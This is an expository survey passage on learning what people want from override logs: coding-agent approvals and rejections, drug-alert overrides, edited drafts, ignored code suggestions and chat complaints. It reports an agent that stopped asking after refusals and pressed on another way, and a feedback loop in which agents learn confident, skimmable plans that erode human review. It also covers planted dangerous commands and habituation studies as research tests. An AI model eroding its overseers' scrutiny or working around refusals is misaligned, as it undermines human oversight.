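Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in ten turns, and the programmer objects to one of them.

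| What the log records | Programmer approves each action | Programmer lets every action run |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals by hand | 99 | 0 |
| Rejections | 1 | 0 |
| Interruptions | 0 | 1 |
| Share of turns interrupted | 0% | 10% |

The programmer's wishes and the agent's work are the same in both columns. A learner might infer from the disappearing approvals alone that the programmer had stopped supervising or had come to trust the agent completely. It might infer from the rising interruptions alone that the agent had got worse or that the programmer had lost confidence in it.

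Anthropic plausibly interprets its data as this kind of shift, but the two trends alone don't establish it. They are averages across users, and the people who approve automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time steered new users towards approving by hand. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be unusually keen. If automatic approval makes turns longer, users have more opportunities to interrupt each one.

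Some interruptions are not objections to what the agent did. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases the person had received enough help to go on alone, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. A system that penalized every interruption, as *RLIF* does with takeovers, would penalize an agent even when the person stopped it because it had helped enough.

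As with robots, a user's failure to interrupt an agent suggests approval only if the user is watching. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt or redirect agents when necessary, but 40.2% said they let an agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both, and the same person may monitor some tasks more closely than others.

Rejections can also be ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it respected the earlier refusals. A refusal may mean "don't run this command" or "don't solve the problem this way", and the log records both the same way unless the person adds a comment.

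### When one click settles many later cases

The option "Yes, and don't ask again" creates a *standing permission*, which approves the current action and later ones, overriding prompts that have not yet appeared. According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing it for `npm test` can save a rule that covers any command beginning with those words in every future session in the same project. Choosing it for a chain of commands can save up to five rules. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

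Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed tools such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. About 62% had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

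A standing permission could be better evidence of a preference than a single yes, because the person has chosen to stop deciding case by case. But it may show only that they wanted the prompts to stop. A programmer who allows all Python commands after approving the same test script six times has probably thought about little besides that script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. It attributes the practice to the hundreds of prompts people would otherwise have to answer.

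People seem more hesitant when they set rules in advance than when a prompt interrupts them. In Yan's experiment, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things, before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, but they often said yes when the prompts came. Of the 148 actions that exceeded the task and went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

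If a person gives an agent standing permission to run tests and it runs them 200 times, the log contains 200 actions that the person never considered individually. A learner should treat them as the result of one choice, made with the first few cases in mind. Because the person is no longer prompted, the learner also gets no new answers that could show whether they have changed their mind.

Salerno and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about ordinary approvals. They argue that repeated clicks on "allow" should not, by themselves, count as evidence that the user wants the system to decide the same way in future, because the user may be tired or facing a deadline. One practitioner in their study said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

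### Measuring whether anyone is still checking

Treating approvals as success can make later approvals even less informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. A tired person approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce more such plans, which make careful review even less likely. The paper does not measure this effect in a deployed agent.

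They propose several ways to detect declining oversight:

| Measure | Warning sign | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Shorter reviews with the same approval rate, or no extra time for complex actions | The person recognises familiar requests |
| Rate of disagreement | Fewer rejections over time or as complexity rises | The agent has improved, or the person now interrupts instead |
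| Requests for more information | No extra questions when the stakes rise | The prompt already explains enough |
| Planted errors | The person approves a known mistake | The mistake was too subtle to be a fair test |
| Later audits | Reviewers disagree with past approvals | The reviewers know how things turned out |

The first two columns follow the proposals by Mitchell and colleagues, and the third lists other explanations a learner would have to consider. Disagreement is especially hard to interpret in coding agents. A programmer who switches to automatic approval stops rejecting anything at a prompt, so a measure based on prompts alone would show oversight collapsing even if the programmer watched every step. The measure would need to include interruptions and compare tasks of similar difficulty.

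Planted errors give the most direct evidence, because the researchers know which answer is right. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command was one such test, and an employer could run a harmless version on real projects, where programmers have something to lose. But frequent tests would change the behavior they measure, because people who expect a planted error every hour will read more carefully than people who expect none. When the tests stop, they may go back to approving prompts without reading them carefully.

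Mitchell and colleagues also warn that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff performance. Programmers who learn that short review times count against them can leave each prompt open for ten seconds before approving it unread, and the log would show longer reviews even though nobody was reading more carefully.

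## Edits, rejected suggestions and complaints to language models

When a programmer rejects an agent's command, the agent often has to guess what they wanted instead. But someone who edits a model's draft supplies the wording they preferred, and someone who complains in a chat may explain what was wrong. A programmer who ignores a code suggestion gives no explanation, but coding tools collect huge numbers of these responses.

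### From edits to a written preference

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a method called CIPHER, which leaves the model itself unchanged and keeps written notes on what the user seems to prefer. For each new writing task, it works as follows:

1. It finds up to five similar earlier tasks and the notes stored with them.
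2. A language model merges those notes into one description, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The model writes a draft with that description in its instructions.
4. The user edits the draft, and the method counts how many words or word fragments they inserted, deleted or replaced.
5. If the count is small, the method stores the description it used. Otherwise, it asks the model what preference would explain the edits and stores the answer.

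The user can read and correct these notes. In the tests, GPT-4 played the user and edited 200 drafts per task to fit hidden preferences, which varied with the type of document. Compared with no learning, CIPHER reduced total editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Summaries needed more editing with two simpler methods, which inferred a single preference for all document types, than with no learning.

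Later work trains the model on the edits. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that an edited draft can serve as a text to copy, as one half of a comparison (the edited version is better than the draft), or as a score (more editing means a worse draft). They tested the first two with simulated users, some of whom fixed everything they disliked while others fixed only part of it each time. The table shows how much editing the trained models' summaries needed, as a multiple of the draft's length, so lower is better.

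| How the model learned from edits | Users who fixed everything | Users who fixed part |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Copying the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Comparing it with the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Copying barely helped when users fixed only part of a draft, because the edited text still contained things they disliked. Comparison assumes only that the edit improved the draft, like the robot methods that treat a corrected motion as better but not ideal. But comparison was not reliably the better choice. When users fixed everything, it made summaries worse than no training did. For emails, it worked about as well as any method, whether users fixed everything or only part of the draft.

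### Three changes to one email

Suppose a model drafts this email for Sam:

> Dear Priya, I hope you are well. The budget meeting, where we agree next year's spending, is on Tuesday at 3. Best wishes, Sam

Sam shortens it and sends:

> Dear Priya, The budget meeting is on Thursday at 3. Best wishes, Sam

Sam changed the day because it was wrong, and cut the explanation of the meeting because Priya runs it. Sam always deletes "I hope you are well".

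| Change | Words affected | Where the lesson applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday becomes Thursday | 1 | This meeting |
| "I hope you are well" goes | 5 | All Sam's emails |
| The explanation goes | 6 | Emails to people who know about the meeting |

The edit affects 12 words, and only one of them corrects the error that could have made Priya miss the meeting. A model explaining the edit may write "prefers short emails", which fits the other 11 words. If Sam next writes about the meeting to a new colleague, CIPHER will probably retrieve that note because the topic is similar, and the draft will leave out an explanation the colleague needs. The learner has no evidence that the cut was for Priya until Sam puts the explanation back.

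Sam's change from "Tuesday" to "Thursday" is ambiguous too. It corrects a mistake by the model if Sam's notes said Thursday. But if they said Tuesday, the model followed them correctly, and training it to write "Thursday" would teach it to contradict its instructions. A learner needs to store the request along with the edit to tell these cases apart. It can recognise Sam's phrasing habit from repeated edits, since Sam deletes the same greeting whoever the recipient is.

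Real edits mix these purposes as well. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited a model's drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents, although the model had worked from details they supplied. Other changes were matters of taste, such as using "comfortable" in place of "cozy". Some looked like typing errors, which could teach a model something the writer never meant, just as accidentally tilting a robot's arm can teach the robot something unintended.

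### What people leave alone

The fact that a sentence survives editing doesn't show that the user likes it. Baumler and colleagues found that participants' edited texts were still closer in measured style to the model's writing than to their own unaided writing. Yet the participants felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as their own writing did. They may have cared about different features from those the researchers measured, or not noticed the model's stylistic patterns. Either way, a model that learned from the surviving sentences would partly be learning its own style.

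People may also edit very little. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes studies that asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. In the first study, edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers changed their planned analysis to focus on whether people edited at all rather than how much.

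This is a problem for results from simulated users, which never tire of editing. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of Gao and colleagues' summary test, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. With the simulated user, two learning methods did better than no learning after a single edited summary. With people, only one of the methods brought a significant improvement over time. Everyone in that group seemed simply to cut sentences, and the researchers doubted that the method had caused the gain.

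Gröner and Chiou note that an unchanged summary could mean that the draft was good or that the reader was lazy. They excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, because they assumed it always needed work. A company that learns from its users' edits has no such rule for deciding which users' unedited drafts to ignore.

### When a code suggestion is worth showing

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post from September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

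In the simplified version they give, the model earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer doesn't, and gets 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when $p$ is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. If the reward is $a$ for acceptance and $-b$ for rejection, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$, which is 50% when $a$ and $b$ are equal. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it could lead to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

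The training method needs users' responses to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor repeatedly releases a new version and collects fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours each time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

These two figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the number they ignored would fall from 70 to 49. This is better evidence than a higher acceptance rate alone, which a hospital can produce by hiding unpopular alerts. But the calculation assumes that both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions. Jackson and colleagues also do not report whether the accepted code worked or how much of it programmers kept.

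### What an ignored suggestion can mean

Programmers keep typing by default when a code suggestion appears, so an ignored suggestion is weak evidence about the code it contained. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source code suggestion system that records "not accepted" if the programmer makes any other edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It applies the same label whether the programmer saw a mistake, spent 11 seconds checking a long suggestion, typed the same code by hand, or was answering the phone.

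The suggestion may also have been reasonable, but the model had no way to predict what the programmer wanted. Jackson and colleagues point out that even a model with perfect knowledge sometimes couldn't tell what the programmer would do next. The reason for a rejection doesn't matter much for deciding when to interrupt, because an ignored suggestion is a distraction either way. It does matter if a developer uses the same data to teach a model which code is good.

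*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses a similar problem with chat answers, where users might show approval by copying the text. It separates whether the user likes an answer from whether they react at all, and treats a copy as the result of both. Suppose users like 60% of answers but copy only half of those. A learner that treats silence as dislike would count 70% of the answers as unwanted, when the true figure is 40%. Users liked about 43% of the answers they didn't copy. To correct for this, the learner has to estimate how often people react to answers they like, which will vary with the task. For example, a user who asks for a date can simply read it, but has to copy a cover letter to use it.

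### How often people complain, and about what

In chat, a user may correct the model in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. They counted four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

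| User's message | WildChat (everyday use) | LMSYS (mainly people testing models) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 30 of 34 contained feedback | 43 of 74 |
| Fifth or later | 85 of 86 | 24 of 25 |

Most of the feedback was negative. These rates are probably too high for chats in general, because the WildChat conversations were mostly long and the LMSYS ones came from an earlier collection of conversations that contained feedback. The definition of negative feedback is also broad. It includes asking for a label on a chart's axis, even though the user may have thought of the label only when they saw the chart.

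Refusals accounted for little of the dissatisfaction, since they made up less than 3% of the model's responses. In the LMSYS data, requests that led to negative feedback were of slightly lower quality than random ones, so unclear requests may have contributed. Some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request, so a system that only produced more of what people praised would learn to comply with such requests.

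### When training on complaints helps

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model answer requests that had drawn complaints, once from the request alone and once with the complaint included. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of answers. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions written for testing, and WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests from real users. The table gives the results for WildChat data, and higher scores are better.

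| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Written from the request alone | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the complex ones, where Vicuna did worse than before training. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained on answers to complaints learns to supply what people wanted but did not ask for, so it may follow clear instructions less closely.

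Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the idea that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had models revise answers that real users had complained about. A large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. When only the revision that used the complaint succeeded, a language model judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relied on that judge would often conclude that the complaint had not helped.

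Another language model judged whether each revision had resolved the problem, which weakens this evidence. Its agreement with human annotators was poor on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24) but good on answers where the researchers had inserted errors (0.81). On those answers, complaints that stated the fix raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. The study also trained no models. A biased judge could have lowered some scores in the earlier study, but that would not easily explain why complaints helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, since the same judge scored both.

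A newer training method avoids rewriting the answer. In Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the model reads its old answer twice, once with only the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added. Each word or word fragment $y_i$ then gets a score:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(y_i \mid \text{conversation, next message, answer so far})}{P(y_i \mid \text{conversation, answer so far})}$$

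Suppose a user asks for YES or NO only, the model answers with a full sentence, and the user objects. If the objection lowers the probability of one of the extra words from 0.4 to 0.04, that word scores about −2.3, and training makes it less likely. In the examples studied, scores were near zero when the user's next message was unrelated, so the model learned little from it.

The model Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests after training on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and its score on hard maths and coding requests fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The method cannot distinguish a helpful correction from a user's attempt to steer the model towards unsafe answers.

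### Thanks for a failure

People may also fail to complain about a bad result. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's tasks, using a separate model to judge from simulated users' reactions which attempts had succeeded. In an online shop, some users warmly thanked the assistant for trying and left without a purchase. One version of the judge mistook these reactions for approval. In three of its five runs, the assistant mostly stopped buying anything after training on one to three such failures on the first night.

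Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs performed almost as well as an assistant trained on true outcomes for two weeks, but declined later because so few reactions were clear enough to learn from.

Interpreting reactions more accurately did not help in a customer-service test where customers could not see whether the assistant had made the change they asked for. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures. A customer who wrongly believes that an airline has changed their booking has no reason to complain until they discover the mistake.

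### Whether the request was to blame

| Response | What it reveals about the user's wishes | How the request could be the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Edited draft | Wording they accepted in place of the model's | Their notes were wrong or left something out |
| Accepted or ignored code suggestion | Whether they took it, but not why | They made no request, and the code so far may not show what comes next |
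| Complaint in chat | That something was wrong, and sometimes what | They asked for something vague, or changed their mind |

An edit usually reveals the most because it includes a replacement, but the learner still has to work out which changes apply elsewhere. A complaint can give a reason that an edit leaves out. If Sam had written "Priya knows what the meeting is for", the learner would not have had to guess why Sam removed the explanation.

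The experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests a way to tell whether a request was at fault. If a capable model can fix an answer without seeing the complaint, the request probably contained enough information, and the first answer was a genuine failure. By their measure, the large model could fix the answer this way in 70% of the real cases. If the model succeeds only after reading the complaint, either the user left something out or the model lacked knowledge the user had.

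Those cases exclude many complaints that could never have been fair criticism of the first answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out feedback that would not apply to everyone who asked the same question, and 47.9% of the feedback remained. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been a good answer, so training a system to apply the complaint to everyone would lead it to give vegan recipes to people who had asked only for pasta. The system could instead remember the preference for this user, but that may also be wrong if the user was cooking for a vegan guest.

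## Inferring a reward from a log of overrides

Most entries in an override log record only the override, without the explanation a user might give when complaining about a recipe. How much a learner can infer from an entry depends on how much effort the override took, how much it shows about what the person wanted instead, and whether anyone checked it against evidence from outside the log.

| Act | Effort | What it shows of the desired alternative | Outside check |
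|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a drug alert | Default | The original order stands | Reviewers graded samples against patients' records |
| Choosing an override reason | Default, plus a click | A stated plan, often not carried out | One team looked for the promised follow-up |
| Dismissing the catheter alert | Default | Nothing | None |
| Pushing a robot arm | High | A direction, with side effects | Researchers had assigned the goal |
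| Taking over from a robot | High | One way to go on, often a poor one | A trained reference robot, in one study |
| Approving an agent's command | Default | Nothing | Planted dangerous commands |
| Rejecting an agent's command | Some | Nothing, unless the person comments | Planted dangerous commands |
| Editing a draft | High | Replacement wording | Mostly simulated users with known preferences |

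The largest logs consist mainly of default responses, which show the least about what people want. Pushes and edits show much more, but the researchers could check most of what they inferred from them only because they had decided in advance what the real or simulated person should want. Users of a finished product have no assigned goals to check the inferences against.

### Two ways to reach 90%

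Suppose a doctor overrides 90% of alerts. Let $h$ be the chance that the doctor did not examine the case and gave the default response anyway. Let $p$ be the chance that an attentive doctor would have chosen that response. Then

$$P(\text{default}) = h + (1-h)\,p$$

Many pairs of values give the same rate:

| Cases not examined ($h$) | Default chosen when attentive ($p$) | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
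| 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 90% |

In the top row, the doctor reads every alert and disagrees with nine in ten. In the bottom row, the doctor reads one alert in ten and follows all of those. A longer log would give a more precise estimate of the 90% override rate, but it could not show which row describes the doctor.

The rate limits $h$ to at most 0.9, so the doctor examined at least a tenth of the cases. An override always reflects a considered choice in the top row, does so about 11% of the time when $h$ is 0.8, and never does in the bottom row.

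Economists face the same problem. *Peer Effects in Consideration and Preferences* (2023) points out that when the default is to do nothing, an observer can't distinguish a decision to do nothing from no decision at all. The paper assumes that people get chances to choose at a fixed rate. This assumption makes the calculation possible, but it can't be tested with the data.

Comparing override rates across different kinds of case can narrow the range of possible values for $h$. Clinicians overrode 60% of the genetic alerts about painkillers when the patient had taken such a drug before, and about 4% when the patient had not. If $h$ was the same for both groups, it was at most 0.04, and clinicians examined nearly every alert. But they may have read the alerts about new prescriptions and clicked through those about familiar refills, so habit could still explain much of the 60%. In the Alabama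 allergy data, the two rates were 98.9% and 98.8%, which leaves almost every value of $h$ possible.

The model also makes the simplifying assumption that each response reflects a person's judgment of one case. This assumption fits alerts better than robots, because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people take over from a robot after progress stalls rather than after a single bad action.

### When people half look

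People can also glance at a case without examining it fully. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this for choices between two options:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better A is than B on careful reflection, $\beta$ is how much attention the person gives this choice, and $\eta$ is a pull towards A that has nothing to do with its value, such as the effect of its position on the screen. A 90% override rate makes the left side about 2.2. An attentive doctor ($\beta = 1$) who feels no pull could produce this rate if overriding is better by 2.2. So could a doctor who gives the choice no attention ($\beta = 0$) and feels a pull of 2.2 towards overriding. The rate also fits a doctor with a $\beta$ of 1 who thinks cancelling is better by 1 but feels a pull of 3.2 towards overriding.

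Xing proves that a learner cannot separate the three quantities from choices alone, however many choices it sees or however large its model is. Even if the learner knows $\eta$ and $\beta$, it learns slowly when attention is low. To tell whether A is better or worse than B by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error, it needs at least 4 choices if $\beta$ is 1 and more than 320 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People look carefully only when comparing B with C, so they prefer B to C 88% of the time, but prefer A to B and A to C only 60% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but the usual method, which fits one score per option, ranks B above A because B's large margin over C raises its score. Xing found that votes comparing 32 chatbots were inconsistent with any single set of scores, though pooling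 different voters and questions could also explain the inconsistency.

### Any reward fits the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including biases and habits. In the two-part model, $h$ belongs to the planner and $p$ is closer to the reward. They assume, unrealistically, that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function fits, because each can be paired with a planner that produces exactly that behaviour.

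A doctor who overrides every alert may want the alerts overridden and act perfectly on that preference, may have no preference and override by reflex, or may want to follow every alert but always do the opposite. The log is consistent with all three explanations, though the last sounds absurd.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. By this measure, the three explanations above are all close to the simplest possible, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so a sensible account of the doctor is about as simple as its opposite. They also argue, without a formal proof, that a realistic account would be more complex,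 because it has to specify which biases people have and how strong each one is.

They give an example from poker in which Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

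*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this result from an ambiguity that researchers have known about since 2000, which remains even when the learner knows how people choose. For example, if overriding and cancelling both became worth 10 more to the doctor, the doctor's clicks would stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, a learner can recover the reward in sequences of decisions only up to a term that depends on the situation. This ambiguity is milder because it doesn't lead the learner to infer the opposite of what a person wants.

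### How much a few assumptions help

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They hope that a learner with a few such assumptions could infer the rest from enough data.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people who moved around a grid towards rewarding squares. Some planned only a few steps ahead, for example, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how they planned and used that to infer what they wanted. The researchers scored each inferred reward by how much of the best possible result a perfect planner would achieve by following it.

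| What the learner assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| It knew the reward in 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 90% |
| People plan almost perfectly, then adjust to the data | About 86% |
| People are noisily rational | 80% |
| People are perfectly rational | 67% |
| Nothing about how well people plan | About 0% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from the impossibility result, and the top two show that a modest assumption can make a large difference. But the neural network planned imprecisely. With perfectly rational simulated people, it scored about 87%, while an exact planning method scored 98%. Shah and colleagues considered this loss larger than the benefit of learning the biases. They also assumed that a person has the same biases across similar tasks, which may not be true of a doctor who reads most alerts after hours but few on ward rounds.

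### What one approval or rejection is worth

The coding-agent figures show how such outside information enters the calculation. Assume that people reject 3% of safe prompts and 13.6% of dangerous ones. The first figure is the rejection rate for all prompts in ordinary use, and the second comes from paid testers who saw a planted command, so the combination is only an illustration. To see how much a response should change a learner's belief, divide its probability in one case by its probability in the other:

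$$\frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{dangerous})} = \frac{0.97}{0.864} \approx 1.12 \qquad \frac{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{safe})} = \frac{0.136}{0.03} \approx 4.5$$

An approval therefore favours "safe" by about 1.12 to 1, which is almost no evidence, while a rejection favours "dangerous" by about 4.5 to 1. Now suppose that 1% of prompts are dangerous. Out of 10,000 prompts, the expected numbers are:

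| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9,603 | 297 |
| Dangerous | 86 | 14 |

About 96% of the rejected commands are safe, so programmers must reject most of them for reasons other than danger, such as a wrong approach or a change they didn't ask for. Most rejected commands would be dangerous only if more than about 18% of all prompts were dangerous. An agent that learned from each rejection that the command was dangerous would soon avoid many harmless commands.

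Ten independent approvals of the same command would be stronger evidence than one, together favouring "safe" by about 3.2 to 1. But the later approvals add little if the programmer is clicking by habit.

People may also reject many of the same commands that other safeguards block. Anthropic's automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers rejected six of those, or about 5%. If people saw only the commands that the check had passed, they would be about 1.7 times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a safe one, instead of 4.5 times, assuming they still rejected 3% of safe ones.

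### Labelling every override "alert wrong"

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) is much more optimistic about overrides. It argues that an override is a labelled preference and "is not noise", since an expert considers a recommendation and chooses a different action for this patient. That describes overrides well when the clinician has read the recommendation and the software records the alternative they chose. In the two-part model, treating overrides this way means assuming that $h$ is 0. Yet the paper opens its argument with the high override rates for drug alerts, many of which doctors may never have read.

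Reviewers' grades show what this assumption would cost. Suppose a learner labels every override "alert wrong", and count the label as correct whenever reviewers approved the override. This is generous, since a doctor can be right to override an alert that was also right to appear. In the three-year inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, the error would be:

| Alert type | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
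| Duplicate drug | 2% |
| Allergy | 3.5% |
| Patient's age | 73.6% |
| Kidney function | 97.8% |

With 1,000 overrides of each alert type, the learner would get about 20 duplicate-drug labels and 978 kidney labels wrong. A longer log would not help, because almost all the kidney labels are wrong in the same direction. It would only increase the learner's confidence that doctors don't need kidney alerts.

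Reversing the label for kidney alerts would cut the error to 2.2% at that hospital, but the reversed label would be wrong for most kidney overrides in the Boston intensive-care units with the new software. Each hospital therefore needs to review its own alerts, and to review them again whenever it changes its software.

### What each remedy can identify

| Remedy | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
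|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | How often people miss a case with a known answer | Whether they are as attentive in ordinary cases |
| Independent review of a sample | How often the response was right, by type of case | Whether the person considered it |
| Response times | Responses too quick for reading | Whether a quick response was careless or easy |
| Repeat exposures | Whether responses change with experience | Whether attention or opinion changed |
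| A question soon after the act | What the person says the act was about | Whether the answer is accurate |

Planted cases do for a log what the examples with known rewards did for Shah and colleagues' learner. If every attentive tester would have rejected the dangerous command, then $p$ was 0 for that command and $h$ was the share who approved it, 0.864. But applying this value to ordinary use, where people approve 97% of prompts, gives

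$$0.97 = 0.864 + 0.136\,p, \qquad p \approx 0.78$$

Attentive programmers would then reject more than a fifth of ordinary commands, which seems far too many if most commands are routine. The testers had nothing at stake, so their $h$ probably doesn't apply to programmers at work.

Independent review measures how often doctors are right to override an alert. If reviewers grade 100 overrides of one alert type and approve 60, the true approval rate for that type is probably between about 50% and 70%. That is precise enough to tell a useful alert from a useless one, provided the hospital samples each type separately. Review doesn't measure $h$, because a doctor can be right to override an alert without reading it.

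Response times contain information that choices lack, but it can be hard to interpret. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, while their response times revealed a little. Quick answers in this experiment meant the question was easy, but a doctor who quickly dismisses an alert may not have read it.

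In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

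In the two-part model, either $h$ or $p$ could have risen. Yu and colleagues favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers mostly comment on problems, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Companies updated their agents during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The typical wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Habit strength, the measure from the Singapore catheter study, has a similar limit, since it measures how consistently people act, whatever the cause.

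Asking people is the most direct way to find out what they meant by an override. Salerno and colleagues found that permission decisions depend on things a log rarely contains, such as whether the action fits the task and how familiar the person is with the agent. They recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An agent could ask which one the person meant in a single question right after a rejection, while they still remember the reason. If it asked every time, though, people would probably answer as carelessly as doctors fill in override menus, so it should ask only occasionally. People may also invent a reason for something they did automatically.

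### Obeying an override without learning much from it

A system has to respond to an override as well as learn from it, and the best-known model of this problem covers both. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know whether the person would benefit from it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person the chance to switch it off.

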